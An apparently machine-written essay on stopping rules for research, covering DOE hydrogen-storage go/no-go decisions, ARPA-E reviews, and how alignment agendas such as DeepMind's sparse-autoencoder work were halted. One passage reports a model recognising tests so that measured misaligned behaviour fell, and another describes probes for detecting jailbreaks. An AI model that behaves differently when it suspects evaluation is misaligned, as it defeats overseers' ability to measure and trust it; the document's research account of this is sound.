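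In *Technology Stage-Gate™*, Ajamian and Koen (2002) argue that technology development needs its own process because nobody can predict its final outcome. They write that product processes depend on the technology working, and that a company that builds a product around technology that may never meet its specification often has to delay or cancel the product. The separate process should have enough structure to manage this risk, but not so much that it stifles creativity.

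Cooper has also published a version of stage-gate for this kind of work. Edgett and Cooper put together an early form from the practice of several leading firms. It has two stages and three gates, and its immediate deliverable is new knowledge or a new capability. At the last gate, the gatekeepers choose an application for the result, and the meeting can double as one of the first three gates of an ordinary product project. The later form, described in Cooper's *Managing Technology Development Projects* (2006), has three stages and four gates and also feeds into the product process. Companies that use it set aside part of their budget for technology projects.

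Gates for technology projects differ from product gates mainly in using less financial criteria. Cooper thinks companies have mismanaged many technology projects by judging them on unsuitable financial criteria, and that these projects have become rare as a result. The Japanese chemical company Toray rates its technology projects on strategic fit, strategic leverage, potential reward, technical feasibility and the likelihood of commercial success. Most of these criteria resemble those on the standard product scorecard. Strategic leverage means how far the company could build on the result, for instance by using it in several business units. This criterion suits knowledge well because a company can use the same finding many times. But all five ratings are matters of opinion, and a persuasive head of research could defend a high score on any of them for years.

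The US government has gone further in treating knowledge as a result. Under the Department of Energy's *Stage-Gate Innovation Management Guidelines* (2007), a successful project on industrial energy use can end in either a product or information, such as a database, a simulation or a description of how a material behaves. The information still has to benefit energy users. The guidelines also include a simple way to make stopping a project easier. Many of the department's awards run in budget periods, and as one period ends, the team typically has to report its progress and apply for the next.

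### Doubts about the earliest research

Edgett and Cooper expect some scientists to object to gates, and advise managers to remind them that a company isn't a university. But people in industry have had doubts too. In a panel discussion published in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Value of Research in the Chemical Sciences* (1998), Francis Via of the chemical company Akzo-Nobel discussed 3M, which many companies regarded as a model for managing innovation. He said 3M had introduced metrics, controls and stage gates to improve its exploratory research, but decided over three years that this was the wrong place for detailed controls. Via concluded that early research needs flexibility and an acceptance of uncertain outcomes, although he also wanted accountability for the research portfolio as a whole.

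This evidence is weak because Via was the only panel member to mention stage gates, he was repeating a report from another workshop, and he gave no figures for what 3M had gained or lost. His account fits Sethi and Iqbal's finding that strict gates can stop teams on novel projects from learning. It also doesn't contradict Exxon's experience, because Exxon's basic research began with a business opportunity, while 3M was trying to gate the search for opportunities.

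According to James Mitchell of Bell Laboratories, about 5% of the laboratory's researchers were free to pursue whatever hunches they liked, without interference from their managers. A company that does this limits its spending on exploratory research through the number of people doing it, and never has to decide whether a particular hunch has failed.

### Six percent hydrogen by weight

The Department of Energy (DOE) has published several of its decisions to stop research, along with the criteria and results. The clearest is about carbon nanotubes.

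Hydrogen is difficult to store in a car because it is a very light gas that takes up a lot of space. In 1992, the DOE began paying the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) to find out whether single-walled carbon nanotubes (microscopic hollow cylinders of carbon) could store it. The project was small, growing from one full-time researcher to at least three over thirteen years.

The first measurements were promising, but nobody could repeat the best ones. Other laboratories then published figures from roughly zero to more than 6% hydrogen by weight, and the differences didn't match the nanotubes' structure or how they had been made. Some early papers implied about 14%, or more than one hydrogen molecule for every carbon atom. The DOE later attributed those results to measurement errors or impurities.

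Research in this state can continue almost indefinitely, because a believer can blame every poor result on a bad sample. But the DOE had set a criterion in advance. Pure nanotubes had to store 6% hydrogen by weight at close to room temperature, and NREL was due to demonstrate this reproducibly in an external laboratory by the last quarter of the 2006 fiscal year, which ended in September. The most anyone had reliably stored in them at room temperature was about 0.6%, and on 30 October the department announced in its *Go/No-Go Decision* (2006) that it would stop applied research on pure nanotubes for vehicles.

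Suppose a car needs 5 kg of hydrogen. At 6% hydrogen by weight, the filled nanotubes would weigh about 83 kg. At 0.6%, they would weigh about 830 kg, nearly as much as a small car, and the car would also need a tank to hold them.

The tenfold shortfall also made this decision easier than many. In Liang's experiments, people kept a product that had just missed its minimum, and a result of 5.7% might have tempted the DOE to do the same.

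The review didn't end with the criterion. If the nanotubes had passed, the reviewers would have stopped there and the research would have continued. Because they failed, the reviewers went on to three more questions:

| Question | Decision | What the DOE planned |
|---|---|---|
| Have pure nanotubes stored 6% at room temperature? | No-go | Stop applied research on them for vehicles |
| Is there a workable path to 6% at room temperature, perhaps by adding metal? | Go | Continue with hybrid materials |
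| Should the programme consider storage at 77 kelvin (about −196 °C)? | Go | Continue, and reassess at the end of fiscal 2009 |
| Are nanotubes useful as model materials for basic research? | Go | Leave most of this to the department's basic science office, and reassess in fiscal 2011 |

The evidence for continuing to work on nanotubes with added metal was mixed. NREL could reproducibly store 3% in them at room temperature, five times the figure for pure nanotubes but half the criterion. It had also reported 4% in samples containing metal, but only at 77 kelvin, and no outside laboratory had verified the result. A year earlier, one of its milestones had been to have an outside laboratory validate a 4% sample at room temperature. A group at the University of Michigan had published a fourfold improvement in other materials containing metal and proposed a mechanism called spillover to explain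 it.

The field's best results had already failed to repeat, so these were reasons to do another experiment but weak reasons to expect success. For the low-temperature work, the DOE could point to metal-organic frameworks, a different class of materials, which had stored about 7% at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). Pure nanotubes had also stored much more at low temperature, with NREL measuring 3% and a group at Pennsylvania State University reporting 6%. But a car that has to keep its fuel that cold is less attractive, and the DOE said that room temperature remained the main goal.

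The three "go" decisions were also vaguer than the "no-go". The DOE set a 6% target for the hybrid materials but no date for reaching it. It set dates for reassessing the other two lines but no targets, so a reviewer in 2009 would have known when to decide but not what counted as failure. The 2006 decision is good evidence that an agency can stop research on a written criterion. It doesn't show that the lines it continued were good, which would depend on whether other laboratories could later repeat and improve on the results.

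Adner and Levinthal might see this as an example of the problem they describe, in which a project that misses its goal acquires new ones. The third question dropped the temperature requirement. The DOE's advisers also had mixed interests. They included experts from car and oil companies, but also the department's own centre for research on carbon materials, of which NREL was a member.

In the DOE's defence, it did stop the original line, and it required a separate justification for each surviving one. It also handled the basic research sensibly. The applied office didn't deny that nanotubes could teach scientists something about how materials hold hydrogen, but said that most of this work belonged with the basic science office and that it would itself emphasise research essential to a workable storage material or system. An applied funder can use this approach to stop paying for a line of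 research without having to argue that it has no scientific value.

### Two decisions with independent panels

The DOE got advice from independent panels on two other hydrogen decisions. The earlier decision, in 2004, concerned on-board fuel processors, small chemical plants that would make hydrogen from petrol inside the car. The department had funded this research for about a decade. It set the decision criteria in October 2003 and scheduled the decision for the following June.

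According to the Department of Energy's *On-Board Fuel Processing Go/No-Go Decision* (2004), the best fuel processors met the criteria for efficiency and power density. But they took 600 seconds to start, when the criterion was under 60, and used 7 megajoules to do it, when the criterion was under 2. These were the best figures from different machines, and there was no evidence that any one machine could achieve them all.

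The panel recommended a "no-go" but wanted fundamental research into on-board processing to continue, because the researchers had made impressive progress. The DOE's decision team accepted the panel's technical findings and ended the programme anyway. It agreed that the technology might work eventually, but thought this highly unlikely within ten to fifteen years.

The team had also looked at the alternatives. Fuel processors were meant to serve drivers until they could buy hydrogen at filling stations, but a new presidential initiative had moved the target for commercial hydrogen technology from 2030 to 2015. If that target was met, the processors would be needed only briefly. NREL estimated that a fuel-cell car whose petrol processor met its 2005 targets would travel 57 miles on a gallon, while the 2004 Toyota Prius, an existing hybrid, travelled 66. A criterion based only on the processor's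 own progress would not have shown that it could meet its targets and still be less efficient than a car already on sale. The comparison with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same job, was therefore probably more useful to the department than the start-up time.

The 2007 decision was about sodium borohydride, a chemical that releases hydrogen when it reacts with water. The car would carry it in solution, and a plant elsewhere would turn the spent fuel back into fresh fuel. In the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Go/No-Go Recommendation for Sodium Borohydride for On-Board Vehicular Hydrogen Storage* (2007), an independent panel unanimously recommended that the DOE stop work on it.

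The panel had to weigh conflicting estimates of whether the design would meet the 2007 target, which was for hydrogen to make up 4.5% of the weight of the whole storage system. Millennium Cell, the company developing the technology, calculated that it would just reach this. But its calculation assumed a 30% solution, which was close to the limit of what would dissolve, and an untested single tank with a movable divider. Using a more realistic 24% solution, analysts at Argonne National Laboratory got 3.5% and the consultancy TIAX got 3.3%. The most convincing figure came from DaimlerChrysler's experimental Natrium car, in which a working system based on an earlier design stored less than half the target.

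The reviewers could therefore have checked the "4.5% by weight" criterion against at least three figures: the developer's calculation, an outsider's calculation or a measurement. A similar criterion should specify which one counts. The panel also judged whether the technology could reach the 2010 targets, and found no promising way to do so. It noted that most of the ideas for improving the system had matured and were unlikely to get much closer to the targets.

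The panel also suggested that some research on making sodium borohydride cheaply might continue, because it could help with another group of storage chemicals, the amine boranes. In all three cases, "no-go" ended one route to a hydrogen car, but researchers could propose using what they had learned on another.

### Changing projects every quarter

The nanotube review came after thirteen years of work. ARPA-E, a DOE agency that has funded high-risk energy technology since 2009, reviews its projects every three months. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects initially run for six months to four years. Before a project starts, the team and an ARPA-E programme director agree on technical milestones. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment of the agency, describes the next steps.

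Each quarter, the programme director rates the project green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. The director also tries to work out why the team missed a milestone. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower it, delay it or drop it. If the team met its targets easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't separately record new targets or dates for existing milestones.

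ARPA-E stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. On average, projects were extended by half a year and received an extra $200,000. Many more projects, 39%, were rated red in at least one quarter. About a third of red projects had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end.

The National Academies committee used these recoveries to explain why ARPA-E might be right not to have an automatic rule, such as stopping any project after two red quarters. If a lead scientist were ill for several months, for example, a fixed rule might end the project for a reason unrelated to the technology. The concern about false kills is fair, but nearly all the projects that ARPA-E terminated were red in their last quarter, so the ratings did matter when a director decided to stop.

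The low termination rate looks less worrying because every ARPA-E project has an end date. If the director does nothing, the funding runs out, usually within about three years. Adner and Levinthal objected to treating research as an option because research has no expiry date, but ARPA-E sets one. The risk of escalation therefore comes mainly from extensions.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to examine how staff manage these projects. They treat staff as holding real options to abandon a project, or to cut or expand its budget or timeline. Staff often made changes, especially to project timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong.

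This imbalance has a plausible practical explanation. ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project up front because it can't be sure that Congress will fund the agency the following year. A team that is meeting its milestones can continue with its existing plan and budget. If a team misses a major milestone, the old plan may no longer be possible and the director has to respond, often generously. An earlier paper, *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), reports that ARPA-E was more likely to expand budgets and timelines than to cut them, although projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to be terminated.

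Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that ended up a similar size. Those that had reached that size through a cut to their budget or timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than the others. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management can limit a portfolio's risk and make public research funding more productive. Staff may have been good at picking out weak projects, but losing money halfway through may also have made those projects less productive, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Short-term outputs are also a limited measure for an agency that hopes for a few transformative technologies.

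In the experiments with the failing valve, new decision makers were often more willing to stop. Programme directors at ARPA-E usually serve for three years, so 70% of projects got a new director at some point, but those projects were no more likely to end early than the others. With only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no sign that a change of director by itself makes a funder much more likely to stop projects. A new director also inherits a plan with an end date, and may see little reason to stop a project that will soon finish anyway.

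All this evidence comes from closely connected researchers. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies committee, and their two co-authors on the 2018 paper were members of it. They had unusually good access to the agency's records. Goldstein also worked on a comparison with other funders, which Azoulay and colleagues summarise. In that comparison, ARPA-E's awards produced patents at a higher rate than similar awards from other branches of the DOE, and publications at an equal or higher rate. But ARPA-E also chooses its projects differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the quarterly reviews.

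### Where the numbers came from

The DOE could write a number into its nanotube criterion because it knew the hydrogen was meant to power cars. A car can carry only so much weight, and it needs a certain amount of hydrogen to travel a useful distance. From these constraints, engineers can calculate how much hydrogen the storage system must hold per kilogram, and then how much the material inside it must hold, without relying on the researchers' opinion of their material.

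The 6% criterion was also lenient. Klebanoff (2007), in *Materials Go/No-Go Decisions Made Within the Department of Energy Metal Hydride Center*, explains that the tank and plumbing are likely to make up at least half the weight of a storage system. The material itself would therefore have to store about 12% for the whole system to reach the DOE's 2010 target of 6%. A nanotube that just met the criterion would have stored about half of what was needed, which makes the failure at 0.6% more decisive.

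Klebanoff directed a group of laboratories that was looking for metal compounds that could store hydrogen. The group started with the needs of a car and then set much looser thresholds for early research:

| Property | What a car would need | What the group required in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen stored, by weight of material | About 12% or more | At least 5%, with potential for much more |
| Material that can take up hydrogen again | Well over 99% | At least 50% after three cycles |
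| Temperature at which it releases hydrogen | 70 to 80 °C, the waste heat of a fuel cell | Below 350 °C |
| Time to refill | About 3 minutes | Less than 24 hours |
| Unwanted gases released | For ammonia, no more than 1 part per million | No more than 1,000 parts per million in total |

By the end of September 2007, the group had investigated 51 materials and decided to continue with 27. The thresholds let it discard nearly half of its candidates without requiring any of them to work in a car yet. Thresholds like these are useful in all early research, because no candidate would meet the final target and any of them could pass if a promise of progress were enough.

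The looser thresholds still left room for judgement. "Potential for much more" is a forecast, and a material that refills in 23 hours would have to become hundreds of times faster. Klebanoff also says the group wasn't completely rigid about the criteria. It kept working on aluminium hydride, which stores 10.1% hydrogen and releases it readily at 100 °C, even though three teams were still looking for a practical way to put the hydrogen back. The scientists doing the work drove most of the decisions, with advice from the DOE and outside reviewers. This may have been less of a problem than in a single project, because a chemist who gave up one compound could move to another in the same programme.

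ARPA-E also works backwards from a use. For a 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid, it would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, because storage that cheap would transform the electricity industry. A projected cost is easier to dispute than a measured physical property, but a team working on an unfamiliar battery could still use the target to set its own milestones. Azoulay and colleagues say the figure later became a benchmark for the industry.

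Azoulay and colleagues think this kind of management works only where a funder can divide its mission into measurable goals and sub-goals. They doubt that it would suit most basic research, where sub-goals are hard to define. Their example is the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, which has a clear mission to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, but nobody has a practical way to measure how well scientists understand a brain. A programme to understand the inner workings of neural networks has much the same difficulty, even though researchers can measure almost everything that happens inside them.

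The hydrogen researchers were also trying to understand how carbon and metals hold on to a gas. The DOE could set them a numerical test because it was funding that work to get a fuel tank. When it considered funding nanotubes as model materials for basic research, it set a date for the next review but no numerical test.

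## How have alignment agendas been stopped or redirected so far?

The Department of Energy stopped its work on pure carbon nanotubes because the nanotubes missed a numerical target it had set in advance. No alignment organisation seems to have ended an agenda that way, but several have stopped or redirected one and published their reasons. The fullest accounts come from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team cut back its main line of research in March 2025, and from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government funder, which cancelled an £18 million award that autumn.

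### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. The activations carry the information the model uses, such as whether a sentence is in French or contains a dangerous request. But a single number rarely corresponds to one idea, so people can't read the activations directly.

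A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in more readable terms. It has a dictionary of features, usually many thousands, and approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises the number of features in use, so nearly all the f's end up at zero. Ideally, a French recipe would activate a feature for French, another for cooking and very little else.

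Many researchers hoped that these features would be the concepts the model used. Nobody has a list of the true concepts to check them against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by how few features they needed and by their reconstruction error, which is the difference between the approximation and the original activations.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already be able to do something that simpler methods could not. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

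They chose to detect harmful requests, including those hidden inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the probe classifies the request as harmful. Training sets the weights from labelled examples and takes very little compute.

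The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still be present when a harmful request is disguised in a new way.

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with public weights, and 4,046 training examples. The training examples included four jailbreaks, and the team kept two others for the test. Both sets also included harmless prompts that looked harmful. Some training prompts only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request, and some test prompts asked it to repeat one in capitals. The 3,850 test examples also came from different datasets, so the test differed from the probes' training in several ways at once.

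Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
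| Linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations | About 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

The last row helps explain the failure. These probes could use everything in the SAE's approximation but still did worse, so the approximation must have lost some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests. The team also trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the original training had included too few, but this closed only about half of the gap.

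SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the problem by other means.

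### More evidence, and an argument about the test

A single task could have been a bad choice, so a parallel study of 113 datasets is important supporting evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to answer yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had been on a newspaper's front page. They asked whether having SAE probes as an option would improve results for a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset, picks the one that does best on validation examples, and then uses it on new examples.

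With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than if SAE probes weren't available. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected much from SAEs in such easy conditions, so they also made the data scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

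It was important to choose a method before seeing the test results, because a researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will find some apparent successes by luck. SAE probes won on individual datasets, but a practitioner couldn't tell in advance which wins would hold up.

The two studies were not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both, and each study used the team's SAEs. By contrast, researchers at Anthropic had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the probe could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique didn't consistently beat a stronger baseline.

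Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, made the more basic objection that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. He thought the negative result was valuable but counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs in particular.

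Marks also thought the team had chosen the wrong sort of task. The harmful-request test came with thousands of labelled examples, which is when linear probes work best. He expected interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect such examples. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model that says what it believes from one that says what people want to hear.

Nanda replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, so the failure still counted against SAEs. He would have been content with a score close to the linear probe's, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He also said that his team disagreed about how much weight this test deserved. One researcher from the early experiments went further than the official conclusion and had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

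The team wasn't sure why SAEs had lost. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail, or the SAEs may have missed or badly represented some relevant concepts, in which case better training would help. Smith and colleagues said that, in hindsight, they were much less certain that even the best possible SAE should win. This fits Adner and Levinthal's "impossibility of proving failure", because each explanation that blames current SAEs is also a reason to build better ones.

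### Did the team have a stopping criterion?

The team does not seem to have set kill criteria for the research. It did describe what would count as success. Ideally, an SAE probe would beat the baseline, but a score that came close in a different way would also be a good sign. However, its published explanations don't mention a score below which the research would end, a date for the decision, or who would make it.

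A strict rule based on this one test would also have gone further than the team wanted. Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Nanda gave three reasons for the change. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers had found many technical flaws, such as missing features. The few successes seemed contrived or confined to exploration, which he found suspicious given how much the field had invested in the technique.

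This is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but an outsider couldn't have checked it. Another team could have pointed to the possible improvements and asked for another year, based on the same results. DeepMind's researchers had helped develop the SAEs they were judging, so they deserve credit for reporting a result that made much of their own recent work look less valuable.

The outcome was closer to a hold than a kill. The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. It said it might return to the research if somebody made significant progress on the main flaws, or if it found a particularly important and tractable question. It didn't say how it would measure significant progress, so this condition for restarting was loose, as the reasons for stopping had been.

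### What the delay cost

Nine months later, the team was more critical of how it had managed the work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, made "significant tactical errors" and progressed much more slowly than it could have. The team had measured reconstruction error and the number of active features when it should have tested SAEs on practical tasks.

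Nobody knew how low a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error had to go, but it was a tempting measure because it was a number that kept improving. A team developing the quiet kettle can learn from interviews with buyers that 60 decibels is quiet enough, whereas an SAE with half the error of its predecessor might be no more useful. The SAE team says it learned little about its main question, whether SAEs could make any set of activations interpretable, in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that popularized the technique.

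The Google DeepMind team doubts that it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without the practical tests. It made this judgement in hindsight, after changing its mind, and there is no comparison team that started testing earlier. Still, the detection test needed little beyond existing SAEs, a few datasets (most of them public) and a baseline that took little compute, so the team could probably have run a version of it much sooner.

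Some later evidence supports the decision. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. The rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness with a steering vector, a pattern they subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner patterns.

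By July 2026, the change looked lasting. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that DeepMind's interpretability researchers have moved most of their effort to other topics and now measure progress with proxy tasks. They have also helped build linear probes, the baseline from the 2025 experiment, into the protections against misuse of Gemini, Google's main AI model. But the team also released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and similar tools for outside researchers, so anyone who thinks the decision was a false kill can continue the research.

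Shah and Farquhar also believe the change significantly influenced other interpretability researchers. If they are right, and SAEs turn out to have needed only another improvement or two, the loss would include the work that other groups gave up as well as the team's own.

### A competition cancelled before anyone had won

ARIA's decision was not a response to a disappointing experiment. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea of keeping a powerful AI system inside a secure facility and using it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. These narrower systems might, for example, help run an electricity grid. One part of the programme would build tools for writing the mathematical models and proofs, another would develop the machine learning needed to use them, and a third would test the results in real industries.

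ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part of its *Safeguarded AI* programme in two phases, much as a company pays for a cheap early stage before an expensive one. According to the programme's funding page, ARIA funded up to five teams in the first phase for three and a half months to develop full proposals. In the second, a single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to work until the end of 2027.

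ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the second phase, opened on 25 June to all applicants, including teams that had received no funding in the first phase. Applicants had until 1 October to submit up to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. They also had to propose technical milestones, which the winner and ARIA would finalise once the project started.

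ARIA cancelled the selection at about the time of the deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them.

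ARIA had not yet chosen a team, and no milestones existed, so no team had failed one. An excellent team could also have met every published selection criterion even though ARIA no longer needed the project. The criteria covered applicants' technical ability, organisation and motivation, and the benefit to Britain. Applicants were asked to allow for general AI progress when forecasting their own results, but nothing in the call came closer to testing whether the project was still needed.

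Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that the selection would probably end with no winner. He says it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

This is one anecdote, told by the people who made the decision, but it resembles the experiments on escalation. The person running the programme already had the information that justified stopping, but it took a colleague further from the work to suggest stopping. The people in the conversation also controlled the money, which helped. ARIA seems to have needed a conversation and a call, while the Department of Energy's decision on fuel processors took from October to June and involved an independent panel.

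Cancelling so quickly caused problems for applicants, who had spent months preparing proposals and looking for other funders. Other work also depended on the project, which made it harder to stop cleanly. The winning organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for some of the tools in May 2026 and take over maintaining their code in 2027, so the cancellation left gaps elsewhere in the programme.

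ARIA had wanted the new organisation to do research and to set an example in security and governance, since the technology could be dangerous if used carelessly. Faster progress at AI companies may make the research unnecessary, but it doesn't create a non-profit with unusually strong safeguards. ARIA's published explanation covers only the research.

### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money to the tools. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. Her revised plan from that month, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for the move and says that the larger budget will widen the tools' scope and speed up their delivery. She also thought governments were less likely to agree in time on a system for deploying powerful AI only behind mathematical safeguards, so the programme would concentrate on making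 society more resilient.

Her evidence fits Dalrymple's forecast. She cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software package on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But she adds that people's ability to check whether such software is correct has not kept up. AI progress therefore made checking tools more valuable while making the machine-learning project less valuable, which gave ARIA an obvious place to redirect the money.

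ARIA also changed the applications part of *Safeguarded AI*. The programme page says AI progress had falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that dangerous general-purpose models might not become openly available. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of funding for work on physical systems such as power grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Teams with existing contracts could finish their projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well.

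ARIA named the hypothesis that failed, which makes its decision easier to assess than most. Readers can check whether dangerous models became openly available and consider whether the rest of the plan depended on that hypothesis. ARIA could have said when the programme began that it would end the work if the hypothesis failed, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

### MIRI runs out of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit and one of the oldest alignment organisations, ended its main research effort because progress was too slow. In 2017, it had begun looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with today's machine-learning methods. By the end of 2019, it reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results.

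A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had gone about it badly. He thought advanced AI might arrive before research at this pace could produce anything useful, so it was better to look for something faster.

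A slow project with a good chance of eventual success may be worth continuing if its result will be just as valuable in twenty years. It is worth much less if the result is needed before somebody builds a dangerous AI system. This argument for stopping slow projects depends on a guess about when that will happen, so people who expected advanced AI to take much longer could reasonably have continued the same research.

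MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders couldn't judge how much it had achieved. The researchers who had been most excited about the project also decided when to give it up, which the escalation experiments suggest is a bad arrangement. They eventually stopped, although donors were still willing to fund them. MIRI had received more than $6 million in 2020 and chose not to hold a winter fundraiser until its plans were clearer.

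Some staff left, others moved to different experiments, and a few tried to rescue the old project. Trying to rescue it made sense for researchers who still believed in the theory, but MIRI acknowledged that this took time away from looking for better ideas. In 2023 MIRI changed direction more drastically. Malo Bourgon (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the organisation now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It would continue some research but would probably give higher priority to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

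### A four-year goal that lasted ten months

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The experiment in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 was part of the team's early work.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had become less of a priority than new products. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research.

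Neither explanation was that the research had failed. The four years would have ended in July 2027, so the team had used less than a quarter of its time. Some of its ideas survived in other groups, but no team remained accountable for the original goal. If Leike was right about the computing power, a review of the team's results would have been unfair, because reviewers might have blamed its ideas for problems caused by a shortage that management had created.

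### Anthropic's date for interpretability

In April 2025, a few weeks after DeepMind cut back its SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more ambitious goal for interpretability. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. In his essay, Amodei compared the ideal tool to a precise MRI scan of a model's inner workings and said recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track.

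Anthropic set a date for the goal but published no consequence for missing it. "By 2027" could mean before January 2027 or at some point during that year. Interpretability has to find most of the problems on a list, but it is unclear who would compile that list. As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced reaching, changing or dropping the goal.

Anthropic handles some other safety goals more formally. Its *Previous goals* archive lists targets that it has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, it set a target of building a stronger internal programme for attacking its own safeguards by 1 January 2027, and it recorded the target as completed on 6 October. It has also renamed a project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided that the old name suggested too narrow a method for the original aim.

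Recording such changes makes it harder to move a target unnoticed. The interpretability goal could easily be added to a list like this, with a test and a named judge, and Anthropic could still continue the research if it missed the target. For now, Anthropic could readily announce a success, but it might miss the goal without anyone having to decide what to do next.

### What triggered each decision

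The main reasons for these decisions fall into four groups:

| Case | Trigger | What existed beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's SAE research | A baseline won | A description of success, with no threshold or date | Most effort moved elsewhere, and SAEs remained as a tool |
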